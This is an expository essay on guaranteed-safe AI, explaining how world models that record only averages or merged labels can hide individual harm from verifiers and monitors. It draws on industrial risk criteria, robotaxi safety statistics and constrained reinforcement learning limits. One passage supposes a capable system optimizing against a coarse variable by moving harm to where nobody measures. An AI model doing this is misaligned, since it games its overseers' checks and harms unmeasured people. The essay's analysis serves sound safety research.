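# Harms a World Model's Variables Cannot Show: How to Find and Bound Them

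## What a world model's variables can and cannot show

Guaranteed-safe AI is a family of approaches to AI safety in which a developer supplies an AI system with a quantitative guarantee about its effects on the world. The guarantee may be a formal proof or an upper bound on the probability of an unacceptable outcome. Either way, it covers quantities in a mathematical model, such as a population's average exposure to a pollutant or the pressure in a vessel once every second. Harm often happens at a finer scale than these quantities. For example, a correctly proved bound on average exposure can hold while some people in the population are harmed. Reactor designers, statisticians and environmental regulators face the same difficulty, and many of the methods for handling it come from their fields.

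### The parts of a guarantee

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) named the approach and described a guarantee as the joint product of three parts. One part is the world model, a mathematical description of how the system's actions change its surroundings. It takes a state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over the next state and over what the system will observe. It returns a set rather than a single distribution because some uncertainty, called Knightian uncertainty, cannot be given defensible odds.

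The safety specification states mathematically, in the world model's variables, which outcomes are acceptable. It assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of world model and policy, the rule by which the system chooses its actions. The number might be the probability that some limit holds. The verifier is the algorithm that computes or estimates this number and, in the best case, produces a certificate that a small, trusted program can check. If the number falls in a range that people have declared permissible, the system counts as guaranteed safe relative to that model.

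Dalrymple and colleagues require a world model to describe the world "at a level of granularity that is sufficient for expressing the safety specifications". Granularity here means how finely a model distinguishes people, places, times or kinds of state. The model does not have to cover everything, and they say the right amount of detail depends on the specification and on where the system will operate. In a footnote, they add that a more abstract state space may make some specifications easier to express and verification more tractable, but may also make predictions less accurate.

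Recording an average instead of individual values can greatly reduce the number of states a verifier has to check. Suppose a model records the exposure of each of 10,000 people on a scale of 100 levels. It has 100 to the power of 10,000 possible states, a one followed by 20,000 zeros. A model that records only the average, on the same scale, has 100 states, and a verifier can check them one at a time. The simpler model is also easier for human reviewers, who have to read it and judge whether it fits the world.

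But the requirement ties the model's detail to the specification, which may have little to do with who gets hurt. If the specification concerns only an average, a model that holds only the average is detailed enough. The definition ties the model's coverage to the specification in the same way, by asking it to cover every future effect "relevant to the safety specification". The specification's author uses whatever variables the model offers, and the modeller supplies whatever variables the specification needs, so the two can agree perfectly without either accounting for any individual person.

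### Where the work stands

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder, runs a programme on the approach with a budget of £59m, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* web page. Its first director, David Dalrymple, was also the lead author of the framework paper. In the founding thesis of the programme, Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, proposed a "gatekeeper". AI tools would help experts to write a world model and a specification, other AI tools would search for a proof that an autonomous system meets the specification, and the system would go into service only if the proof passed a checker. People would audit every change to the models and specifications, because the whole certificate rests on them. He gave a sample specification, which in half-words reads:

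P(there is a person v whom the system harms, and who would have come to no harm had the system done nothing) < 1/10,000

The formula ranges over persons, so we can evaluate it only with a model that shows whether each person v came to harm, which an average cannot show.

The programme has since changed course. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025), Dalrymple said that every frontier model of the previous twelve months had exceeded his expectations, and that he now expected many of the capabilities the programme had meant to fund to arrive by default. Nora Ammann then took over as director. In *Safeguarded AI*, the second version of the programme thesis (May 2026), she reported that £18m once meant for fine-tuning machine-learning models had moved to open-source software that many AI agents can use to write and check formal models, specifications and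 proofs. She said the programme had also changed because timely international agreement on a gatekeeper workflow had become less likely.

Cybersecurity is now the first field of application. ARIA has put £22m into eight cybersecurity projects and dropped a planned funding call for cyber-physical applications, in which software acts on physical processes. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* funding page lists a newer call, opened on 4 September 2026, for security-critical components with machine-checked proofs "under clearly stated threat models and assumptions".

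Cybersecurity is probably the easier place to start because its models can leave less detail hidden. A model of a program can hold the program's entire state, and a proof about a cryptographic library has little reason to average anything. Even there, detail below the model can matter. Dalrymple and colleagues mention formally verified systems that attackers broke through physical properties of the underlying hardware. Ammann's list of possible later applications includes epidemiology, climate and weather prediction, energy dispatch, and water and wastewater operations, all fields where modellers routinely work with aggregates.

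The 2026 thesis keeps most of the original ambition for models and specifications. Ammann wants a common language for state spaces that may be continuous or infinite-dimensional, for dynamics of any type, and for both Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty. Her example of a specification is an upper bound on the probability of a harmful outcome relative to doing nothing. This is close to the 2024 formula but looser, because "a harmful outcome" can mean either an injured person or a town whose average is too high.

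Outside ARIA, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists world models with formal guarantees as worth researching, but says that sound abstractions of physical laws (coarse models whose predictions include everything the finer system can do) remain hard to construct. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn their own verifiable models, and cites research in which the error introduced by such an abstraction could be measured.

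### A town with a safe average

An AI system runs a plant in a town of 10,000 residents, and what the plant releases reaches all of them to some degree. In arbitrary units, injury begins above an exposure of 50. The specification requires the mean exposure of the residents to stay at or below 10, a fifth of the injurious level, which looks like a comfortable margin. Under the system's policy, 9,800 residents receive 7 and 200 receive 57. The mean is

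(9,800 × 7 + 200 × 57) / 10,000 = (68,600 + 11,400) / 10,000 = 8.

The verifier proves that the mean stays below 10. The proof is valid, and 200 people suffer injury.

The *fine state* is the detailed situation, here the list of 10,000 individual exposures. The *coarse state* is the model's summary of it, here the single number 8. *Coarse-graining* is the rule that maps each fine state to a coarse state, here adding up the exposures and dividing by 10,000. The *fibre* of a coarse state is the set of all fine states that map to it. The fibre of 8 contains every list of 10,000 exposures that adds up to 80,000. That includes the list in which each resident receives exactly 8 and nobody is injured, as well as the list with 200 people at 57.

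*Hidden harm* is harm present in some fine states of a fibre and absent from others. If *a* is the coarse-graining, a coarse state *c* hides harm when there are two fine states *x* and *y* with *a*(*x*) = *a*(*y*) = *c*, such that somebody is harmed in *x* and nobody is harmed in *y*. Whether harm is hidden depends on both the variable and its value. If the mean exposure is 60, at least one resident must be above 50 and therefore injured, though the mean doesn't identify who. If the mean is zero, nobody is exposed. A mean of 8 is compatible with either harm or no harm. The most harm it could hide can be calculated exactly, as part of the tests of a variable.

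Models commonly lose such distinctions by averaging over people, space or time, or by grouping different kinds of situation under one label.

| What the model combines | The coarse value | A harmless state with that value | A harmful state with that value |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Pupils eat 700 kcal at lunch on average | Every pupil eats about 700 | Ten pupils eat nothing and the others a little more |
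| Space | The bath water averages 38 °C | The water is evenly warm | The water is scalding near the tap and cool at the far end |
| Time | A car averages 50 km/h over an hour | The driver keeps to a steady 50 | The driver crawls through traffic, then passes a school at 100 |
| Kinds of state | The alarm panel reads "no alarm" | The air is clear and the detector works | The room is full of smoke and the detector's battery is flat |

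A reader who sees the word "mean" can ask about the spread across people, places or hours, but a merged label gives no sign that it combines different states. Somebody decided, perhaps years earlier, to count no signal from a detector and clear air as one state, and nothing on the panel would lead a reader to question that decision.

A learned model may leave out a variable without anyone having decided to omit it. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 163 works, describes how training compresses a history of observations into an internal state. The compression can discard what distinguishes a hazard from its absence and still keep enough to predict the average reward or reconstruct the image. Some systems are designed to predict only what planning towards a reward needs. Two histories may then be equivalent for the reward but differ in the variable on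 which a safe choice depends. Wang and colleagues remark that a feature's irrelevance to reward is no evidence that it is irrelevant to safety.

The studies they collect support this mechanism well, showing lost information and degraded behaviour in particular, mostly experimental, environments. But none measures how often such a loss leads to an accident in the field.

### Why the verifier cannot catch it

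In the formal definition of Dalrymple and colleagues, the verifier takes the policy and the world model as inputs, but not the actual list of exposures. Suppose that in a second town the same system produces an exposure of exactly 8 for everyone. If the model holds only the mean, the two towns have the same model and the same policy, so the verifier must return the same answer for both. If the question is whether anybody suffers injury, that answer cannot be right for both towns, and improving the verifier's algorithm cannot fix this.

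A stronger grade of assurance also does not reveal harms that the model's variables leave out. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0 to level 10, where level 10 means a sound bound on the probability of failure with a proof short enough for a person to read. A level-10 proof about the town's mean still covers only the mean. They also rank world models, and level 4 is for those that engineers have formally verified as sound abstractions of the laws of physics. Such a model could predict the mean with complete reliability and have no other variable, so it would omit the 200 people at 57 just as a crude model would.

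A false model is a different failure. If the model predicts a mean of 8 and the real mean is 14, a single accurate measurement of the mean would expose the error. The framework has defences against this. The model can include its own uncertainty, and if it is wrong with probability at most ε in each time step, a guarantee over *n* steps holds with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at one in 10,000 per day, the bound is about 96% over a year. Operators can also compare observations with the model while the system runs, and switch to a backup when the two disagree. Neither defence helps in the town, because the model is right about every quantity it contains. That makes ε zero, so the formula gives a probability of 1. A monitor will measure a mean of 8 every day, as predicted, and never trigger the backup.

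A third kind of failure is a faulty proof, in which the conclusion about the mean does not follow from the model. An independent checker, a program small enough for people to verify by hand, is a good remedy. It would correctly accept the town's proof, whose conclusion does follow from the model.

The footnote about abstraction is a weaker warning than it seems, because it covers only lost accuracy, which modellers measure. The town's model still predicts the mean exactly, but it can no longer be used to answer a question that the specification left out. Wang and colleagues likewise point out that a planner may find no violations in its model and still be unsafe because the model omits the relevant event.

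The problem is largely a bad specification, and the remedy is to write a better one. Someone who cares about injuries should have written "no resident above 50", and the granularity requirement would then have forced the modeller to represent residents. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss how hard specifications are to write, and they want the risk criteria in them to come from collective deliberation. But people who settle for a mean usually have reasons. The measuring station may report only a mean, the finer model may be too large to verify, or the regulation may set its limit on the average. In each of these cases, better intentions alone would not add the missing variable to the model.

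A formal definition of harm can have the same problem. In an appendix, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest, as a starting point only, that an event causes harm if it leads to an outcome worse than some default and an alternative event would have led to a better one. For convenience they use a single outcome variable, on the ground that several outcomes can always be combined into one. This works as long as the variable keeps the 10,000 individual results separate. If its value depends only on the town's mean, the plant may have harmed nobody by this definition, provided the default mean is 8 or higher.

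To be conservative within the framework, the modeller can keep the mean and add the question "is anybody above 50?", answering "possibly" whenever the mean allows for someone above 50. The verifier would then not certify the town. It would not certify the harmless second town either, because the model represents both the same way, and a bound that rejects everything is no more useful to an operator than one that accepts everything.

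People therefore have to do most of the work. Ammann observes that as AI systems take over the search for proofs, trust rests increasingly on the specifications and the assumptions around them. She wants tools that show auditors edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. The choice of variables is one such assumption, and it is easy to overlook because it appears in the model only as a list of names, not in an equation.

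### The order of the task

Anyone writing or judging such a bound must first decide whose harm counts, the single resident's or the town's, because whether a variable is too coarse depends on what it ought to show. They then express that decision mathematically, as a limit on an expected value, on the worst share of cases, or on each person's exposure. Finally, they test whether that harm could occur without showing up in the variables, look for groups whose losses disappear in a total, and work out how many people an action might harm when only averages are available.

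When a model's variables have to stay coarse, the error needs a bound, and the technique for finding one depends on what the model leaves out. Reactor designers keep a margin for the hottest point in the core. A probabilistic model that merges states needs a bound on how differently those states behave. If a verifier checks a controller only at certain times and places, the bound has to cover what happens between them. Climate modellers have to estimate what happens inside a grid cell. Some of these bounds assume that the hidden detail still looks as it did when somebody last measured it. A capable system that optimizes against the coarse variable can make that assumption false by moving harm to where nobody measures. Analysts therefore have to account for optimization before they decide whether to spend money and effort on a finer model, a larger margin or more measurements.

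## Choosing whose risk to limit: the individual or the population

An industrial plant can put a few people at high risk year after year, or threaten many people at once in a rare accident. Regulators of chemical plants and nuclear power stations therefore limit both individual and societal risk. Individual risk is the yearly probability that an activity kills or harms a specified person. Societal risk is the frequency of accidents that harm a given number of people or more.

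*Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied* (Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues, 2018) shows why one limit is not enough. Two accidents can carry the same individual risk even if one would kill a single person and the other more than 100, so a limit on individual risk does not distinguish between them. A limit on societal risk does, but it does not depend on who the victims are, and the same household could bear most of the danger.

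### Three summaries of one list of accidents

Suppose an analyst lists every accident that a plant could cause, with its yearly frequency and the people it would kill. She can summarise the list in several ways:

- The individual risk of a person is the total frequency of the accidents that would kill that person.
- The FN curve gives, for each number N, the total frequency F of accidents that would kill N or more people.
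- The potential loss of life is the expected number of deaths a year. To find it, she multiplies each accident's frequency by its deaths and adds up the results.

If a plant has only one possible accident, which has a frequency of 1 in 10,000 a year and would kill 100 people, each of those people has an individual risk of 1 in 10,000 a year. The FN curve is flat at 1 in 10,000 from N = 1 to N = 100 and then drops to zero. The potential loss of life is 100 × 1/10,000 = 0.01 deaths a year. Adding up the individual risks of all 100 people gives the same figure, as does adding up the heights of the FN curve at N = 1, 2, 3 and so on. For any list of accidents, the potential loss of life can be calculated from either the individual risks or the FN curve, but it isn't enough to work out either of them.

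All three measures leave out part of the list. Individual risk omits who would die together, the FN curve omits who would die, and the potential loss of life omits both. Even everyone's individual risk and the whole FN curve together don't capture all the original detail. Suppose two villages have 100 residents each, and a plant could have two equally likely accidents that kill 100 people each. Each accident might wipe out a different village, or one might kill half of each village and the other the remaining half. The individual risks and the FN curve are the same either way, so anyone who cares whether a community survives needs another variable.

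### The British limits

*The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988) distinguishes a tolerable risk from an acceptable one. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety in Great Britain, published it after the inquiry into the Sizewell B power station recommended that HSE set out its approach. People tolerate a risk when they live with it to get some benefit and expect somebody to keep it under control and reduce it where possible. They accept a risk when they are willing to take it more or less as it is.

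HSE extended the approach to other industries in *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001). It treats an individual risk of death above 1 in 1,000 a year as unacceptable for workers, apart from fairly exceptional groups. The limit is 1 in 10,000 a year for members of the public, who have the risk imposed on them. HSE regards a risk below 1 in a million a year as broadly acceptable and compares this level to the risk of death from electricity.

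HSE gives only one criterion for societal risk, which is that an accident killing 50 or more people is intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. The figure comes from a study of the industrial installations on Canvey Island in the Thames estuary, where ministers judged the risk to be just tolerable after improvements. HSE warns that the criterion applies directly only to major industrial installations and may not be valid for a burst dam or a crowd crush. Anyone who applies it to an AI system therefore has to justify it separately.

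Operators must reduce risks between the unacceptable and broadly acceptable levels until they are "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). Under *Edwards v. National Coal Board* (1949), which gave the phrase its meaning, an operator must adopt a safety measure unless the money, time or trouble it takes is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. An operator that meets the numerical limit may therefore still have to reduce risk further. HSE also expects good practice whatever the estimated risk, and it says the individual limits rarely decide a case because most industries keep risk well below them.

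HSE staff later needed limits for accidents of other sizes. *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* (the Control of Major Accident Hazards regulations), which HSE has since withdrawn, drew a line through the 50-death point. The line has a slope of −1 on logarithmic scales, so an accident that is ten times as deadly must be ten times as rare. Its formula is F = 0.01/N, since 50 × 1/5,000 = 0.01. The guidance put the boundary of the broadly acceptable region 100 times lower. *Confusion over Risk Criteria* (Nicholls and Smith, 2020) plots both lines for accidents with 1 to 1,000 deaths.

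Dutch regulators long used a steeper line than the British one. For fixed installations and accidents with ten or more deaths, their guide value was F = 0.001/N², so an accident ten times as deadly had to be a hundred times as rare. They also limited location-based risk at homes to 1 in a million a year. Location-based risk is the yearly probability that an accident would kill someone who stayed in one place all the time without protection. The Environment Act, in force since January 2024, kept the limit at homes. For societal risk, it directs municipalities to "attention areas" around a site, where people indoors may lack protection against fire, explosion or toxic gas. The old guide value is still a useful comparison because it includes an extra aversion to large accidents that the British line does not.

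### Who the individual is

Assessing every resident separately against a limit on individual risk would be expensive, so HSE uses hypothetical people, each with a fixed relation to the hazard, such as the person most exposed to it. Assessors use several for the public around a nuclear site. One is a child who is always in the nearest house. Another eats the largest plausible quantity of the local food most affected by the plant's discharges. A third stays at the point of highest dose throughout a release, in the worst weather.

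Assessing the risk to a hypothetical person also closes a loophole. HSE describes an employer who periodically dismisses and replaces workers so that nobody is near the hazard for long. Each actual worker's risk is then low, although the job is as dangerous as before. If the assessment assumes a fixed period of exposure, replacing workers doesn't lower the assessed risk. Location-based risk has the same advantage, because it doesn't depend on who lives at an address or how often they go out.

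The weakness is that real people may differ from the ones the assessor imagined. For example, HSE expects employers to adapt precautions for colour-blind workers where safety depends on telling colours apart, and for workers who cannot read the instructions. A specification for an AI system would need a similar check, because a bound for a healthy adult who can follow a warning may not hold for other people.

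### Three sites with the same expected deaths

Consider three sites, each with an expected 0.01 deaths a year, or one in a century:

- At the farmhouse, one resident lives beside a works that has a 1 in 100 chance of killing her each year.
- At the apartment block, a toxic release from a neighbouring plant would kill all 100 residents together. Its frequency is 1 in 10,000 a year.
- On the gas network, 10,000 customers each have an independent 1 in a million chance a year of dying in a leak at home.

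| Criterion | Farmhouse | Apartment block | Gas network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public limit on individual risk: 1 in 10,000 | Fails by a factor of 100 | Exactly at the limit | Passes by a factor of 100 |
| 50 or more deaths: at most 1 in 5,000 | Passes | Passes by a factor of 2 | Passes |
| Extended British line: F = 0.01/N | On the line at N = 1 | On the line at N = 100 | On the line at N = 1 |
| Former Dutch guide value: F = 0.001/N², from N = 10 | Does not apply | Fails by a factor of 1,000 | Does not apply |
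| Former Dutch and current limit at homes: 1 in a million | Fails by a factor of 10,000 | Fails by a factor of 100 | Exactly at the limit |

The farmhouse passes every British test of societal risk, although its resident has a one in ten chance of dying in an accident at the works within about ten years. Only the limit on individual risk protects her. The farmhouse and the gas network have the same FN curve because in both cases one person dies about once a century.

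The apartment block shows the reverse. Individually, its 100 residents are no worse off than 100 people who each face a separate 1 in 10,000 risk, but a single accident would kill all the residents. The British line barely allows this, and the Dutch guide value does not. Choosing between them depends on whether 100 deaths at once are worse than 100 separate deaths, which is a moral and political question that can't be settled by calculation.

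The gas network looks best by individual risk, and still would if it grew. With 100 million customers at the same individual risk, it would kill about 100 people a year. An individual limit does not depend on the number of people at risk, so it cannot restrain the total harm from a service that reaches most of a country.

In later guidance, HSE staff preferred to measure potential loss of life, because research had questioned the use of explicit weights for large accidents. HSE set the upper boundary at 75,000 deaths per million years. This matches the extended line, whose heights of 0.01/N from N = 1 to N = 1,000 add up to 0.075 deaths a year. All three sites have the same score of 10,000, which is tolerable if the operator has done everything reasonably practicable.

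The usual ALARP cost calculation has the same limitation because, as Nicholls and Smith point out, its input is the total expected deaths. HSE valued preventing one death at about £1.65m in 2008, so removing all the risk at any of the three sites was worth £16,500 a year. With a proportion factor of 10, the highest the guidance mentions, an operator might have to spend up to £165,000 a year. HSE intended the factor to rise with individual risk. In the unacceptable region, where the farmhouse is, the operator has to act almost regardless of cost. Without that separate test, the calculation would give the farmhouse no more protection than the gas network.

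HSE treated its societal limits as less binding. Under the withdrawn guidance, inspectors did not enforce reductions when the only ground was societal risk, and asked operators to adopt cheap measures voluntarily. HSE is stricter about new housing. It advises against most developments where a hypothetical resident's risk exceeds 10 in a million a year, partly because refusing permission costs much less than rebuilding a plant. The risk in the apartment block is ten times that level, so HSE would have advised against building it.

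### Better than a human driver on average

Automated driving raises the same choice. A common standard, which the industry calls a positive risk balance, limits total harm: automated vehicles should cause less of it than human drivers over the same distance. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, object that a company could meet this standard while moving risk from one group to another. They imagine a system that halves total road deaths but doubles pedestrian deaths.

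Suppose that 20 pedestrians and 80 other people die on a city's roads each year. After the change, 40 pedestrians and 10 others die. Total deaths fall by half, so the system easily meets the average standard, although it makes walking twice as dangerous.

Koopman and Widen propose that engineers treat safety as a set of constraints instead of a single net risk to minimise. One constraint could be a positive risk balance, and others would limit particular patterns of harm. They also discuss harm that crash figures can miss. The San Francisco fire department reported 74 incidents of robotaxis interfering with its work, 11 of them in or near the Tenderloin, a small and disadvantaged district.

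Defenders of the average standard argue that refusing the system also leads to deaths. In the example, a regulator who blocks it spares 20 pedestrians but lets 70 other people die, and a rule that ignores those 70 needs a justification. The argument is strongest if everyone walks and rides about as much as everyone else. If the city has a million such residents, each person's yearly risk falls from 100 in a million to 50 in a million, even though the risk of each walk has doubled. Nobody is worse off, so a limit on each person's total risk would allow the change.

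The case for letting pedestrians' risk double so that car occupants' risk can fall is much weaker if some people hardly ever ride in a car, because they bear the added risk and may get nothing in return. It therefore matters whether the risk moves between different people or only between different parts of the same people's day. Deaths by type of road user are a useful warning, but they can't settle this. Limiting pedestrians' risk doesn't always mean giving up the whole gain. A developer may be able to keep most of it by making the car drive more slowly near crossings, losing only the part that depends on endangering pedestrians. How large that part is depends on the system.

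The figures published so far for one robotaxi company, Alphabet's Waymo, show no such shift. Waymo compared its vehicles with human drivers over 271.3 million driverless miles to the end of June 2026 and counted 82% fewer crashes with injuries overall, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (2026).

| Injury crashes involving | Reduction against the human benchmark |
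|---|---|
| All road users | 82% |
| Pedestrians | 93% |
| Cyclists | 86% |
| Motorcyclists | 82% |

If these figures are right, pedestrians benefited more than average, and their share of injury crashes fell to about two fifths of its former level (7% / 18%). This is good evidence that Koopman and Widen's scenario does not hold for Waymo's service in five urban areas. It is weak evidence about other companies, and weaker evidence about deaths, because Waymo has not yet driven enough miles to analyse fatal crashes separately.

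The comparison also depends on Waymo's own benchmark, built from police reports and mileage, with a 32% correction for unreported injury crashes. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, also found that the robotaxis crashed less often than human drivers. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports the study's rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for the robotaxis and 4.06 for human drivers, over about 50 million miles. But Clubic adds that in Austin the robotaxis crashed 4% more often than human drivers. A difference that small could easily be chance, but the overall figure does not show that one city saw no improvement.

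According to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, warned that current data collection is not good enough to monitor a large expansion continuously. In the same article, Koopman argues that companies can use aggregate safety dashboards as publicity that plays down unusual cases and minor incidents.

Some newer research looks at the mix of crash types instead of crash rates. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the types of crashes that automated driving systems (ADS) and human drivers have, given that a crash occurred. The method needs no mileage data, so it can cover every company that files American crash reports. But it cannot show whether anyone's risk has risen. If pedestrian crashes fall by half and all crashes fall by three quarters, pedestrian crashes double as a share of the total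 even though pedestrians are safer.

Rates per mile leave out how people would otherwise have travelled. Koopman and Widen note that mass transit is far safer than human-driven cars, and that robotaxis may attract transit passengers. Someone who switches from a bus to a robotaxi may face a higher risk, even if the robotaxi is safer than a human driver. That person's yearly individual risk would reflect the change.

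### What societal risk criteria leave unprotected

In Dalrymple and colleagues' definition of guaranteed-safe AI, the specification "encodes societal risk criteria". This may mean criteria that a society sets, which could include a limit on each individual's risk. But they also describe a "societal risk curve", the yearly frequency of adverse events of certain magnitudes, which is essentially an FN curve.

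On this narrower reading, the definition does not protect the farmhouse resident, because a specification that contains only the British line would allow a system that gives one identifiable person a 1 in 100 chance of death each year. The granularity requirement would not help her either, because a model can express an FN curve without distinguishing between people.

FN curves are also poorly suited to slow harm because they count the victims of single events. If a plant injures the 200 residents in the town example through years of normal operation rather than in an accident, they might appear on the curve as unrelated cases with one victim each, or not at all.

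The sample specification in the founding thesis of ARIA's programme instead requires the probability that the system harms anyone to stay below 1 in 10,000. This also limits every person's risk, since the chance that the system harms a particular person cannot exceed the chance that it harms somebody. If the limit applies to deaths per year, it rejects all three sites, though it rejects the apartment block only because the probability of a death there equals the limit. But it does not distinguish an accident with one victim from an accident with 100. It is also extremely strict for a widely used service, since with 10,000 users and independent risks, each user's risk would have to stay below about 1 in 100 million a year.

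A certificate for one system also does not bound a person's total individual risk, which includes every hazard they face. Ten systems that each give a resident a 1 in 10,000 risk together give about 1 in 1,000. For chemical plants, Stanley and colleagues assume that ten accident scenarios contribute to the risk and set the target for each at a tenth of the overall level. A regulator of AI systems would have to decide how many systems share the total allowed risk, and revise that number as more come into service.

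A modeller could apply an individual limit without modelling all 10,000 residents. With HSE's method, the modeller could keep the town's mean and add a few hypothetical persons, including the most exposed one. Modelling that person would have shown the injury that the mean did not show, and the verifier would have rejected the policy.

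## Writing the limit: expected value, tail risk or a cap for each person

A limit on the most exposed resident is only one of several that an author can place on the town's 10,000 exposures.

| Quantity | Value in the town |
|---|---|
| Mean | 8 |
| 98th percentile | 7 |
| Average over the worst-off 5% of residents | 27 |
| Average over the worst-off 2% of residents | 57 |
| Highest single exposure | 57 |

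Injury begins above 50, so a limit of 50 detects the 200 injured residents only if it applies to the worst-off 2% or to the highest exposure. Some of these limits also take much more work to verify than others. Each can apply to people, as in the table, or to futures, the different ways events might unfold under a policy. Most research on AI systems applies limits to futures.

### A limit on the expected cost

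In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. Researchers usually add a safety limit with a *constrained Markov decision process*. This model has states, actions and a probability for each possible next state, given the current state and action. It also has a cost for each step, such as 1 whenever a robot enters a danger zone. If C is the total cost of a run, the policy must satisfy

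E[C] ≤ d

where E[C] is the average of C over all futures, weighted by their probabilities, and d is the budget.

Checking whether a fixed policy meets this limit takes little compute. The expected cost from a state is the cost of that state plus the average expected cost from the states that may follow it. This gives one linear equation per state, and computers can solve very large sets of these equations. To find the best policy within the budget, a solver solves for the expected number of times the policy takes each action in each state. Total reward and total cost are both weighted sums of these numbers, so the task becomes a linear program, a kind of optimisation problem with efficient solvers. Altman derives these programs in *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria*.

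An expected cost can hide bad outcomes, just as an average across people can hide injuries to some of them. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, give the example of a policy whose cost is 0 in 90 runs out of 100 and 100 in the other ten. Its expected cost is 10, within a budget of 25, but one run in ten has a cost of four times the budget.

A guarantee that holds "with high probability" may still concern only an average. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, with high probability, every policy the method selects keeps its expected cost within budget. The probability covers chance in the learning process, and a single run may still exceed the budget. Anyone who reads that a system is "safe with 99% probability" should check whether the 99% is the chance that a run is safe or the confidence that the average cost is within budget.

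### A limit on the probability of harm

A *chance constraint* limits how often the total cost may exceed the budget:

P(C ≤ d) ≥ 1 − δ

where δ is the allowed probability of a violation. This is the same as a limit on a percentile. If δ is 2%, the 98th percentile of C must be at most d. Financial analysts call this percentile the value-at-risk.

The town passes a limit of 10 on the 98th percentile across people, because its 98th percentile is 7. It would also pass if the 200 injured residents received 5,700 instead of 57, because a percentile does not depend on the size of the values above it. Křetínský and Meggendorfer (2018), in *Conditional Value-at-Risk for Reachability and Mean Payoff in Markov Decision Processes*, criticise percentiles for ignoring outliers in this way. The town's 99th percentile is 57, which would reveal the injuries, but whoever writes the limit would have to know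 to choose that percentile.

The percentile for two sources combined can also exceed the sum of their separate percentiles. Suppose a second plant opens and has the same effects on the town as the first, but its 200 victims are different people. Each plant alone has a 98th percentile of 7. Together they give 400 residents 64 and everyone else 14, so the combined 98th percentile is 64. A regulator who approved each plant on its own percentile would miss this.

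Chance constraints take more work to verify than expected costs. Whether a run will exceed its budget depends on the cost it has already accumulated, so the verifier has to track that total along with the state, which multiplies the number of states. *Computing Quantiles in Markov Reward Models* (Ummels and Baier, 2013) gives an algorithm whose running time grows exponentially with the size of a decision process. If the policy is fixed, the time grows with the size of the numbers in the model, which is manageable when costs are small whole numbers. *Convex Approximations of Chance Constrained Programs* (Nemirovski and Shapiro, 2006) instead solves an easier problem whose solutions all satisfy the chance constraint, but this rejects some acceptable policies.

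Testing can replace proof only when δ is fairly large. To show with 95% confidence that the chance of a violation is below 1 in 1,000, a tester needs about 3,000 independent runs with no violation, and for 1 in a million, about 3 million. Stanford's lecture slides *Chance Constrained Optimization* call a level of 0.999 meaningless unless the analyst is sure about the tails of the distribution.

Engineers can also write a probability limit in *temporal logic*, a formal language for statements about the order and timing of events. For example,

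P≤0.0001 [ F≤365 harm ]

means that the probability of reaching a harmful state within 365 steps is at most 1 in 10,000. Other operators express "always" and "until", as in "the valve stays shut until the pressure has dropped". The probability of ever reaching a harmful state equals the expected cost in a model that charges 1 the first time harm occurs and nothing afterwards. A verifier can therefore check it about as cheaply as an expected cost. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (2026) contains a similar conversion for the requirement that a system stay in a safe set at every step, which adds a variable to the state and then solves a constrained Markov decision process.

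This takes little extra effort only if someone has marked which states count as harmful, and nobody can mark an injury in a model that holds only the town's mean.

### A limit on the average of the worst cases

*Conditional value-at-risk* (CVaR) is the average outcome within the worst stated share of cases. Its calculation can use a formula by Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, who developed it for investment portfolios. If α is the share of cases in the tail, then

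CVaR = the minimum over u of { u + E[max(C − u, 0)] / α }

The term max(C − u, 0) is the amount by which the cost exceeds a threshold u. In the town, the best threshold is 7. The 2% of residents who receive 57 exceed it by 50, so the average excess over all residents is 0.02 × 50 = 1. CVaR is therefore 7 + 1/0.05 = 27 for the worst-off 5% and 7 + 1/0.02 = 57 for the worst-off 2%.

CVaR is the minimum of the formula over u, so a verifier can get an upper bound from any choice of u. With u = 10, the bound for the worst-off 5% is 28.8, slightly above the true value of 27. A certificate therefore needs only a number u and a proved upper bound on the expected excess above it. Rockafellar and Uryasev also show that CVaR is never below the percentile at the same level, so a limit on CVaR limits the percentile too.

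Whether a CVaR limit rules out a harm can depend heavily on the size of the tail. In the town, the average over the worst-off *n* residents is 7 + 10,000/*n* when *n* is at least 200. It exceeds 50 for a tail of 232 residents and falls just below 50 for 233. An author who sets a limit of 50 on the worst-off 5% unintentionally allows 200 people to be injured. The CVaR in that case is about 27, and it would be about the same if just 20 residents were each exposed to 500. The author can lower the limit or narrow the tail. CVaR equals the mean when the tail is the whole population and the highest exposure when it is a single resident.

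When costs cannot be negative, a limit on the mean also limits CVaR, because the tail's average is at most the mean divided by α, as *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) notes. The resulting limit is usually loose. The town's limit of 10 on the mean guarantees only that the worst-off 2% average at most 500. Guaranteeing an average of at most 50 would require a limit of 1 on the mean.

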